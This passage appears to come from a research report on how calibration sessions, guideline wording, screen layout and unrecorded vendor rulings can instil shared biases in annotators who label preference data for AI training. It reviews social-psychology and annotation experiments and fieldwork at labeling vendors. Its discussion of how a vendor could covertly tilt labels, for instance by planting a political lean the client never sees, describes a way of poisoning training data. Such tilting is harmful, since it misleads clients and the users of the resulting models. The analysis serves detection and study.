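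Raters may not need the group discussion in calibration sessions to learn a shared interpretation of the guidelines. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay raters to either collaborative frame-of-reference training or a self-paced version that they completed alone. The two methods were equally effective when judged against experts' scores, and more than 99% of the raters' scores were within one point of the experts'. A vendor could therefore probably teach an interpretation through documents and practice tasks, without a meeting. This would have an advantage for a client, which could ask to see the documents.

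A later experiment used stricter control groups to separate the effects of different parts of frame-of-reference training. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings strengthened the effect. The instructional content raised agreement between raters but not their accuracy. Teaching a shared standard can thus make ratings more reliable without making them more valid. The comparison with annotation is weakest for open cases, which have no correct score to train toward.

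### Judgments made in company

Workplace studies rarely separate the trainer's influence from that of the other trainees, but laboratory experiments can. The classic ones use an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. No estimate of how far it moves is correct, because the light doesn't move. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) asked 19 people to estimate the distance 100 times each. Each person settled into his own range, and their median estimates varied from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

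Sherif then tested eight pairs and eight groups of three. In half of these, members judged alone for one session and then together for three, and their estimates converged. One pair's median estimates were 6.81 inches apart when the members judged alone and 0.34 inches apart in their last session together. The other groups judged together from the start and agreed almost immediately. When their members later judged alone, they kept to the group's norm, and the medians of any two members of the same group were less than an inch apart.

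Whether people first judged alone or together affected how closely they agreed. In their first session together, the judgments of pairs with no earlier experience of the task differed by at most 0.07 inches. Of the four pairs whose members had already judged alone, three still differed by more than an inch in their first joint session. Sherif suggests that a group has less influence on people who have already found their own way of judging. An annotator who learns a ruling during onboarding has had no chance to find one, so a bias taught then might influence them more than one introduced in the third week.

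Only about a quarter of Sherif's subjects thought the others had influenced them. This is some of the best evidence that a whole workforce of raters could develop a shared bias even if every rater judges honestly.

Nobody had chosen the norm for these groups in advance, but in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif tested whether he could set one himself. He had the same helper, posing as an ordinary subject, make estimates alongside seven people, one at a time. The helper kept his estimates within an inch of a number Sherif had assigned, which rose from 2 inches for the first person to 8 for the last. When each person judged alone in a second session, their median estimates ranged from 2.65 to 7.83 inches, in exactly the same order as the assigned numbers.

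Six of the seven people gave more estimates within the planted range when alone than they had with the confederate present. For the last person, the number rose from 17 out of 50 to 40. Sherif thought people may resist a suggestion in company, because yielding is unpleasant, and accept it once they are alone. So annotators who label separately after a calibration session may be no more independent than they were in the meeting.

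The experimenter's remarks could also shift the estimates. When he told someone whose estimates centered on about three inches that he was underestimating, the estimates tended to rise to five or six inches. Sherif gives few details of this test, although it is the closest match to a reviewer's feedback.

In Ankara, Sherif told 20 students that the light would move to the right or to the left, and they reported 837 of 1,000 movements in the suggested direction. He then tested 17 people at Harvard and Columbia twice, suggesting the opposite direction the second time. The share of movements reported in the suggested direction fell from 87% in the first session to 65% in the second. Sherif thought the first suggestion might have persisted for some people. Some annotators may likewise keep following a bad ruling for a while after a client has it withdrawn.

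A light that isn't moving is an extreme open case, and groups have less influence when people can see the answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several confederates give the same wrong answer. MacNeil and Sherif report in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* that the group influenced about 37% of these judgments. This contrast fits the worked example, where the ruling changed labels only on open pairs.

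### How long a planted norm lasts

People join and leave annotation projects, so a tilt in judgments would have to survive turnover to affect labels over a long contract. In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested this using the same illusion. Without confederates, participants settled on estimates of about 4 inches. In one version, three confederates in a group of four claimed to see the light move 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgments, which counted as a generation, the experimenters replaced one member with a newcomer, starting with the confederates.

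The exaggeration persisted for several generations after the last confederate left, but it shrank quickly. Jacobs and Campbell explained that each newcomer estimated a little lower than the people he had learned from, so the group gradually returned to its natural level. They concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition, although they had expected their strongest conditions to create a lasting one.

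MacNeil and Sherif thought the planted norm had been too extreme. They repeated the experiment with high school students and a wider range of estimates. The confederates estimated between 9 and 15 inches in one version and between 15 and 21 in another. The experimenters then followed each group for eight generations without confederates.

| Generation without confederates | Average estimate, 9–15 inch norm | New member's estimates within that norm | Average estimate, 15–21 inch norm | New member's estimates within that norm |
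|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 inches | 93% | 15.9 inches | 55% |
| 2 | 10.6 inches | 82% | 13.1 inches | 23% |
| 4 | 9.9 inches | 70% | 8.2 inches | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 inches | 29% | 7.0 inches | 0% |
| 8 | 7.3 inches | 25% | 6.5 inches | 0% |

In groups that never had a confederate, the average estimate stayed between 3.8 and 6.0 inches. By the fourth generation, nobody in the other groups had ever met a confederate, yet newcomers still gave 70% of their estimates within the moderate norm. The extreme norm had almost disappeared by then. Each version had only two groups, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the moderate norm clearly lasted longer.

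An arbitrary rule can last longer still if people have no reason to change it. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three people, without communicating, had to choose numbers that added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would have worked. The experimenters assigned one to each group and explained it to every newcomer. Groups given a complicated procedure had changed it to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups given an easy procedure kept it for all 11 generations, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

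An annotator judging an open pair is drawn toward the reply he thinks is better. A ruling that offended most annotators would probably need constant enforcement, while one that most found reasonable, such as preferring the kinder reply when the guidelines permit either, might last as long as the project. These experiments probably also exaggerate how fast a ruling would fade, because Jacobs and Campbell's newcomers learned the norm only from the people in the room, and it weakened slightly each time it was passed on. A vendor gives every recruit the same worked examples and answer key, so the hundredth recruit learns the ruling as fully as the first, and it lasts until somebody edits the documents.

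Annotators also have few ways to discover that a ruling is bad. In a later experiment, people in several chains built towers one after another and could learn from their predecessors. When the experimenters tested the towers' stability before measuring them, builders found it harder to tell whether a new design would score well. They copied more, and each chain's designs became more distinctive. Scores rose steadily when the experimenters measured the towers immediately. Annotators are more like the builders who had to wait, because they may learn whether a reviewer liked a label but are unlikely to see whether the reply helped the user.

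MacNeil and Sherif caution that nobody in their experiment had a personal stake in how far a light moved. They expected attitudes on politics or religion to last a long time, even after they stopped serving any purpose. If so, a vendor that wanted to plant a political tilt would find it harder with annotators who disagreed with it and easier with annotators who already leaned that way.

### Discussion among like-minded people

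*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After talking among themselves, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives were more conservative.

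In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers add that discussion made opinions within each of the two camps less diverse. Views became more extreme and more alike even in anonymous statements, so people were not just being polite to their group.

Nobody had deliberately introduced a norm into these groups. If a vendor recruited mostly people with similar politics and had them discuss disputed items, it could accidentally produce a shared political tilt, which might be stronger than the recruits' original opinions. A client that surveyed annotators before the project and found a mild political lean could not assume that the labels would lean only mildly.

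Discussion can favor one side for a reason unrelated to who takes part. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied juries deciding on punitive damages. Discussion raised the dollar awards. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award were more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Calibration sessions could have a similar asymmetry if annotators find it easier to argue in front of colleagues that a chatbot shouldn't lecture people than that it should correct someone who hasn't asked. Separate teams would then tend to drift the same way without any instruction from the vendor, though none of these studies tested this with annotators.

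The jury study also shows that discussion does not always produce uniformity. When jurors rated the severity of the punishment on a scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. It also made dollar awards more erratic. Members of one group may agree on an answer while another group, given the same case, agrees on a different one. Similarly, two annotation teams that held separate calibration sessions might each report high agreement within the team and still disagree with each other.

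The Colorado result applies only partly to annotators. The participants were ordinary citizens giving their own opinions, with no guidelines to follow and no reviewer to satisfy. Clear guidelines should reduce the effect of a group's politics on its judgments, and a workforce with mixed politics might not become more extreme at all. On the other hand, annotators may face pressure to agree that the Colorado groups did not, because a trainer can declare one answer correct and their pay can depend on agreeing with it.

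## Experiments that change the annotation instructions

Researchers who build datasets have run experiments that are closer to a vendor's work than those studies, whose participants were not labeling text to train a model. In these experiments, people label the same items under different instructions. When the researchers assign the instructions at random, a difference in labels too large to be due to chance must come from the instructions.

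### Personal opinion and a written standard

Many of these experiments use hate speech, because people sincerely disagree about what counts as hateful. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly assigned 60 UK crowd workers to three groups of 20. Each worker labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

Annotators in the opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and were told to ignore what other people might think. The guideline group had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They were told to disregard their own feelings and were given a link to detailed guidelines. The definition group answered the same question as the guideline group but received only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group,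 or someone for belonging to one.

| Group | What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | A request for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Guideline | The question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Definition | The question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators. The definition group agreed no more than the opinion group, so asking for an objective judgment was not enough to raise agreement. Röttger and colleagues credit the detailed guidelines for the higher agreement, but the sentence about disregarding one's feelings, which the definition group's prompt lacked, may also have contributed.

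The experiment illustrates two ways of collecting labels. Under the descriptive paradigm, a project encourages annotators to give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. Under the prescriptive paradigm, the project writes one belief into its guidelines and asks everyone to apply it. Röttger and colleagues consider neither paradigm better in itself. A researcher studying public opinion needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. They criticize projects that never choose, because the resulting labels reflect neither the range of annotators' opinions nor a single standard.

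Preference data can follow either paradigm. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 annotators in five countries, hired through a labeling platform, and instructed them to follow their individual opinions, not an external rubric. They could ask questions during training, so the answers could still have exposed them to someone else's interpretation. Vendor guidelines like Mercor's are prescriptive but leave some cases unresolved.

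Röttger and colleagues assigned annotators at random, so private opinions probably varied about as much in the guideline group as in the opinion group. Yet the guideline group's labels hardly varied. If every annotator had the same chance of departing from the usual answer on every post, 93.7% agreement would mean departures on about 3% of posts, compared with about 15% in the opinion group. Some annotators in the guideline group must therefore have given labels that went against their own opinions. They were honestly applying a belief that was not theirs, because they had been asked what the criteria implied. An annotator who follows a team lead's ruling on the debt pair is doing the same thing, except that the client may never have seen the ruling.

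The worked example assumed that annotators would follow a ruling 90% of the time. These results suggest that this assumption was cautious, at least for a ruling as clear as the guidelines. The researchers used only contested posts, on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and put ten men and ten women in each group to encourage disagreement. Agreement would probably rise less on ordinary posts, but contested posts better represent open cases.

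Röttger and colleagues measured agreement but not which way the labels shifted. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the shift, because kappa's correction for chance depends on how common each label is. The rarer label must have made up about 21% of the answers in the opinion group, 20% in the definition group and 17% in the guideline group. If the same label was rarer each time, the guidelines changed its share by only 3 or 4 percentage points, while kappa nearly quadrupled. A client that monitored only the share of posts labeled hateful would then have seen little change.

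Röttger and colleagues value prescriptive guidelines because anyone can read and challenge the belief that annotators are applying. They also accept that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgment. A ruling given in a chat channel but not added to the guidelines also fills a gap. It leads annotators to agree, as prescriptive guidelines do, but not everyone can read or challenge it.

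### Context, questions and layout

Interventions much smaller than detailed guidelines can also change labels. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues on racial bias in labels for offensive language. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when given a short note that its dialect was probably African American English. Such notes reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

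The note gave annotators context without redefining offensiveness. Most people would probably consider the new labels better, since someone unfamiliar with a dialect can mistake ordinary speech for an insult. But a client who received only the labels would see a shift in one direction and couldn't tell that a single sentence had caused it. Such a sentence can correct a bias or introduce one, depending on what it tells annotators.

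Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) that people label the same object differently depending on whether the question is factual (does it have a certain feature?) or normative (does it break a rule about that feature?). They also found that models trained on factual labels make notable errors when used to judge whether something breaks the rule, although developers often assume that the two kinds of label are interchangeable.

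In the debt example, a vendor could keep the client's accuracy guideline the same and ask annotators either whether a reply repeats a false claim or whether it violates the guideline. An annotator might notice the false claim about interest and still decide that a friendly reply with a useful schedule doesn't deserve a violation. This example extends a finding about other kinds of judgment to chatbots, but the distinction between a fact and a verdict exists in most labeling forms.

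Even the screen layout can change the label totals. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 US crowd workers to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone completed a tutorial with definitions and examples. The researchers then randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet in each layout.

When both categories appeared on one screen, annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive, the lowest shares of any layout. Annotators who judged all their tweets for hate speech, then all of them again for offensive language, marked the most hate speech, 33.5%. Those who did the two rounds in reverse order marked the most offensive language, 59.0%. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. They also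 cite a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second.

These shifts are part of t, the shared tilt in the earlier model, because all annotators who use the same layout are exposed to its effects. Nobody in these experiments had a political aim or a view about the right answer. A vendor could cause a similar shift by redesigning its software to save time.

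Kern and colleagues trained copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested the models' ability to detect offensive language on a test set that combined all five layouts. Average accuracy, with the two classes weighted equally, ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen labels to 80.2%. The models also classified some tweets differently. Some of these differences would have occurred even if the layout had stayed the same, but the researchers did not repeat any layout with a second group of annotators, so the experiment doesn't show how many.

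### Examples that annotators copy

The examples in annotation instructions affect what annotators write as well as what they choose. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that test how well models read and reason. Crowd workers wrote the test items after reading instructions that included a few examples. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's instruction examples shared one dominant word pattern, such as "how long" or "what is the name", and 60.5% of the items workers wrote had the same pattern.

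Workers sometimes exaggerated a pattern in the instructions' examples. In Quoref, a dataset about working out which person or thing a word refers to, 36% of the examples in the instructions asked for a name, compared with 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. The instructions for Quoref and several other datasets where this happened had more examples than most, so adding examples does not reliably prevent it.

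Some patterns can come from the task itself rather than the instructions. Anyone writing questions about the duration of events will use "how long" a lot. To test whether the examples in the instructions also contribute, Parmar and colleagues compared items that workers wrote with and without examples for two datasets. They found the dominant pattern substantially less often when there were no examples. They also note that datasets with similar tasks had different dominant patterns, which matched their own instructions.

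The copying affected model scores. The researchers trained T5, a language model from Google, only on items that contained the dominant pattern. The smaller version averaged 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it, while the larger version averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the items cut the gaps to 4.0 points for the smaller version and 1.4 for the larger. A model can therefore learn a pattern that began in the instructions, but varied data and a larger model both weaken the effect.

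People can pick up a habit from instructions and pass it on to others who have not read them. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, examined conversations in which people played a digital assistant and asked users about films. More than half of the sentences in the assistants' guidelines contained a form of the word "like", and the assistants used it in the first turn of 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of the users' first replies contained it too.

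Hansen and Søgaard tested whether a word could cause this by asking crowd workers to answer an imagined question about their taste in films. They collected 40 answers to each version of the question, which used "like", "love" or "prefer", and people were significantly more likely to use the verb in their question. Repeating the verb also made a model trained on the conversations less robust. A BERT model that recognized statements of taste lost 5.3 points when the researchers replaced "like" with a longer phrase of similar meaning. It lost 13.2 points on Reddit comments, though some of that drop comes from the change of setting.

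Word choice is easier to influence than the choice of a reply, and clients would not care much which verb their annotators use. Another result in the same paper is more useful here. In about 900 conversations about booking cinema tickets, the assistants had one of two sets of guidelines, which listed the film, city and theater in opposite orders. The film came up before the city in 75% of conversations when the guidelines listed it first, and in 57% when they listed it last. But under both sets, the city came up before the theater about 90% of the time, and the film came up before the theater 86% to 88% of the time.

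In Hansen and Søgaard's figures, the order of the instructions changed only one of the three sequences, the one on which people had no strong habit. This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that guidelines influence the structure of a conversation. The ruling in the worked example is also limited to influencing choices on which people have no strong habit.

### How firm preferences are

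The evidence so far concerns categories and written items. A preference between two chatbot replies might be easier or harder to influence, depending partly on how firmly people hold it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies when users want a chatbot to draw on what it remembers about them. Ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. When someone had called one reply only slightly better, the judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers left those pairs out of their model tests.

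Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many labels don't record a preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

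A second case from PRISM is closer to vendors' rulings. A user had asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the chatbot declined to take a side. One annotator rated this reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem either balanced or evasive, and that the rating depends on which interpretation comes to mind. If a team lead ruled that neutral replies are evasive, this annotator would presumably give the lower rating every time. He would then be more consistent and agree more with colleagues who had heard the same ruling.

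The paper also uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing in different words. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but these changes were individual noise that went in both directions, so the averages differed by only 1.1 points. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 because the wording shifted ratings mostly in one direction, as a shared bias would. This is only suggestive evidence about annotation guidelines, because it rests on three pairs and the wording differed in the requests, not the instructions.

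Ghafouri and colleagues also found that a project can shift its labels by choosing which annotators to keep. They grouped the requests in PluriHarms by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. The less variable half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Removing the most variable annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

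A vendor that dismissed "inconsistent" annotators could therefore unintentionally make the labels stricter without changing any instructions. However, the measure may count careful annotators as inconsistent. Requests on one theme can be mild or serious, and an annotator who distinguishes between them will give more varied ratings than one who considers them all dangerous. The researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale, which probably reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

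The paper proposes checking whether annotators give the same answer at different times, with different wording and in a different order. These checks would catch the annotator who couldn't decide how to judge "Hello". The paper acknowledges that they would miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the client meant something else, because that annotator's answers are consistent. They would also miss a whole workforce that learned one such interpretation in onboarding.

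### Training people to compare

The experiment closest to vendor training for pairwise preferences is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants compared two short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. All participants first learned that each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50.

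People can reasonably compare such routes in at least two ways. They can count the points earned so far, which the paper calls partial return, or judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available, which it calls regret. A vehicle that turns away from its destination to pick up a coin may do better on partial return and worse on regret. Two people who know the scoring perfectly can therefore prefer different routes, just as two people can see the merits of both replies to the woman with the debts and choose differently.

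In the first of three experiments, with 124 participants, the researchers displayed each route's partial return or its regret. They didn't tell anyone to use the number, but choices moved toward whichever standard it represented. In the second experiment, which resembled onboarding, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, showed them a detailed example of how to apply it, and had them practice with feedback. These people's later choices fit the standard they had learned better than a control group's choices did. In both experiments, chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time.

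The third experiment changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced a shift too small to distinguish from chance. In a follow-up with random events in the game, a question the researchers had designed to favor a third standard moved people significantly toward regret instead. This is a small laboratory example of drift, in which a wording change has a different effect from the one intended.

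Training did not always carry over to a new task. When people learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged routes in a new game about a spaceship, those who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned the harder calculation of regret chose much as the control group did. The researchers attributed this to mental fatigue. This suggests that a simple rule such as "choose the kinder reply" would carry over to new pairs better than a complicated one.

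The researchers want people to compare things the way a training algorithm assumes they do, because this usually makes the reward model more accurate, but the same methods could teach a standard that the client does not want. The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each condition. The statistical tests also treat every label as separate evidence, though labels from one person tend to be alike, so the results are less certain than they look. Routes in a game are also simpler than chatbot replies, and people are unlikely to have deep convictions about them.

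### How the effects compare

Few of these studies used the same measure, but some of their results can be expressed as changes in log-odds, the scale the earlier model used for tilt.

| What changed | Share of labels or conversations | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Screen layout, hate speech (Kern and colleagues) | 26.8% to 33.5% | 0.3 |
| Screen layout, offensive language (Kern and colleagues) | 51.6% to 59.0% | 0.3 |
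| Order of items in the guidelines (Hansen and Søgaard) | 57% to 75% | 0.8 |
| Team lead's ruling in the worked example (assumed) | 50% to 90% | 2.2 |

The figures for layout compare the lowest and highest of five conditions, so they overstate the effect of a typical layout change. But they are also averages over all the tweets, including obvious ones that no layout could affect, so the shift on borderline tweets was probably larger. Even so, incidental features of a task seem to have much weaker effects than the worked example assumes. A tilt of 2.2 would need something more like the detailed guidelines of Röttger and colleagues, which told annotators directly how to judge.

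This makes accidental biases from layout or word choice less worrying, though a project can have several at once. Explicit rulings matter more, because annotators who want to do the job properly look for instructions and follow clear ones closely.

### Written instructions and live sessions

In these experiments, annotators received their instructions in writing or through software. A calibration session adds a trainer who can answer questions, colleagues who have already agreed, and a chance to settle cases one at a time. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which tests AI judges of voice assistants, describes one such session. Three contracted raters scored five recordings on their own, then met with a moderator, discussed cases where the rubric was ambiguous and agreed on how to interpret it. The rubric's wording stayed the same, and the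 team recorded its interpretations only informally. The raters then scored 209 recordings.

This is an ordinary way to prepare three raters for a research project, and nothing suggests that it biased their scores. But no comparable group skipped the meeting, so nobody can say how much it changed their judgments or in which direction. The human evaluation in *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing chatbot replies when people disagree, also lacked a comparison group. The researchers deliberately recruited annotators with diverse backgrounds and preferences, then gave them all a training module and a calibration round, with feedback to align their interpretations of the rubric. Without an untrained group, it is hard to tell whether the training removed only misunderstandings or also some of the diversity that the researchers had recruited for.

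The direct evidence is also limited in subject matter, since most of it comes from hate speech, reading tests and games. Annotators might resist a ruling on abortion more than a layout that makes them slightly stricter about insults, and might accept a ruling about warmth without resistance. Many participants were also crowd workers on short tasks. People who work on one project for months, under reviewers who can remove them, have stronger reasons to comply and more time to notice that a ruling is odd.

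None of these experiments concealed a direction from a client, because the researchers both wrote the instructions and used the labels. This may not matter much for annotators' compliance, since a ruling the client has never seen looks the same to them as one it approved. Their compliance in these studies is therefore probably a fair guide to how they would treat a concealed direction. Concealment matters more for detection, but the studies provide no direct evidence about that.

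Researchers could fill much of the gap with an experiment. They would randomly assign annotators to live calibration sessions that settled the same ambiguous pairs in different ways, all permitted by the guidelines, then have everyone label new pairs alone. The difference between the groups' labels would measure the effect of how the sessions settled those pairs. Another group, working only from the written guidelines, would show how far each session had moved people from the text. The researchers could also give the finished labels and the usual quality figures to experienced buyers of preference data, and see whether they noticed any sign of the shift.

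## What is known from working annotation operations

Evidence from working annotation projects is weaker than experimental evidence because nobody randomly assigned the annotators to different rulings. It comes from AI developers' papers, researchers who spent time inside outsourcing firms, and instructions that journalists obtained.

### OpenAI's early annotators

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on people's choices between summaries (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Annotators from the vendor Scale AI read a news article or a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. OpenAI told them to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but gave no rule about copying.

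The annotators ended up rewarding copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, and the copying model's were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they did not think this explained why annotators preferred copies to summaries that people had written. They suspected that some annotators checked for copying because it was a fast way to work. The researchers admit they failed to detect that annotators were rewarding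 a different kind of quality from the one they wanted.

This is close to the worked example, except that nobody issued a ruling. OpenAI's instructions didn't cover how to judge copied summaries, many annotators judged them the same way, and the model learned that preference.

Scale's quality control may have reinforced the habit. The company first taught the task to a few trusted annotators and collected items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into the freelancers' work and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. The correct answers therefore came largely from Scale's own people. If those people rewarded copying, a freelancer who preferred a good paraphrase would have done badly on these items. Ziegler and colleagues don't report what the test items rewarded, so this remains an inference. OpenAI had also given Scale about 100 comparisons labeled by its researchers,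 and Scale sometimes checked its work against a few of them, which should have limited any departure from the researchers' judgments. Ziegler and colleagues add that customers do not see the details of this filtering.

OpenAI changed its approach for the next project. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) recruited annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. The researchers gave the annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. They also trained the annotators to agree with the researchers' judgments and kept measuring that agreement.

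The two papers' agreement figures are hard to compare directly because annotators chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020. Converting the figures to kappa allows a rough comparison, if we assume that annotators pick each position equally often.

| Reddit summaries | Who was compared | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
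| Ziegler and colleagues | Two annotators | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | A researcher and an annotator | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A researcher and an annotator | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

In 2019 annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, which is what a shared bias would produce. The evidence is thin, though. The 38% figure has a margin of error of five points, and in another task, where annotators chose the happiest continuation of a story, they agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. The paper is also inconsistent, because its main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators.

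The change between the two projects is clearer. Kappa between researchers and annotators rose from 0.17 to 0.54, or from 0.28 if the earlier paper's main text is right. Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the task had probably not become much easier. The later project also used different models to write the summaries and switched to labeling in large batches, among other changes, so training may not explain the whole rise. Still, the rise suggests that onboarding, answers in a chat room and feedback can bring hired annotators close to the trainer's judgment on real preference data.

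In this case the client, OpenAI, trained the annotators itself. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", so the labels moved toward the standard OpenAI wanted.

Close supervision did not settle every judgment. Stiennon and colleagues write that judging a summary involves an arbitrary decision about how to trade length against coverage. Their models learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the advantage that the larger model trained on human choices had over one trained to imitate human summaries. The researchers could measure this effect because length is easy to count, but a preference for warmth would be harder to separate out.

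*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI extended the method to a much wider range of requests, some on controversial subjects. The result was InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical study of the system, OpenAI hired 40 annotators through Upwork and Scale. It selected people who did well on a screening test, then trained them and answered their questions in a chat room, as before.

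OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, to see whether the model suited other people's preferences. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators, so the screening test cannot explain why agreement was high. Neither figure measures whether a group judged replies as OpenAI wanted. Comparing the two groups' judgments could reveal a bias that only the screened annotators had learned, but not one that both groups took from the same instructions.

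For the paper's final evaluations, OpenAI asked annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, because this was what it really cared about. The request implies that the training labels had followed different priorities. If so, an annotator could have followed instructions both times by favoring the friendly schedule for the woman with three debts while producing training data and the correction while evaluating the finished model.

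These accounts come from the developer, whose researchers had an interest in showing that their data were good. They are most credible where they report failures, as Ziegler and colleagues do. They also describe projects in which those researchers could talk to the annotators, which is much harder when a project employs thousands.

### Inside outsourcing firms

When the client is further away, the vendor's managers do most of the explaining. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger vendors and staff at a company that buys labeled images.

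On one project in Sofia, annotators outlined damage to cars in photographs and classified its severity. The vendor's founder, whom the researchers call Eva, explained the client's step-by-step instructions at an opening meeting, and an experienced annotator called Ali translated for people who spoke little English. Ali then reviewed the work daily and answered questions on Slack. If he was unhappy with someone's outlines, or if workers' labels were visibly inconsistent, he called the workers concerned into the office. Eva referred to these sessions as "alignment meetings" and said their purpose was "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

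These meetings served as calibration sessions, though they weren't called that. It must often be unclear how severe a dent is, and annotators would have relied on Ali to decide. He did not know what product the labels were for, so he could not have checked his answers against its purpose.

In Buenos Aires, a team had to count and classify vehicles at a gas station for a prospective client that had supplied no categories. The annotators had to decide, for instance, whether an SUV was a car, and they found this freedom uncomfortable. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. Elisabeth, a reviewer, explained that doubts normally went up from annotator to reviewer, team leader, quality analyst and finally the client. On an earlier project she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all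 along.

Annotators do not always notice that a case is open to interpretation. Another client of the Sofia company wanted faces sorted by sex, age group and one of seven ethnic categories. The researchers thought many of these choices were not obvious, such as whether a person was over 65. When asked about this, Ali was surprised. He said that everything was clear, and he believed this was the one project nobody had asked him about. A client that judged its guidelines by the number of questions in the clarification log would have rated these highly.

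Miceli and colleagues found that annotators usually settled doubts by asking a superior, and less often by discussing cases with each other or relying on agreement between annotators. The companies kept little record of who had made each decision or why. When the researchers asked staff to define quality, most said in one way or another that it meant doing what the client expects.

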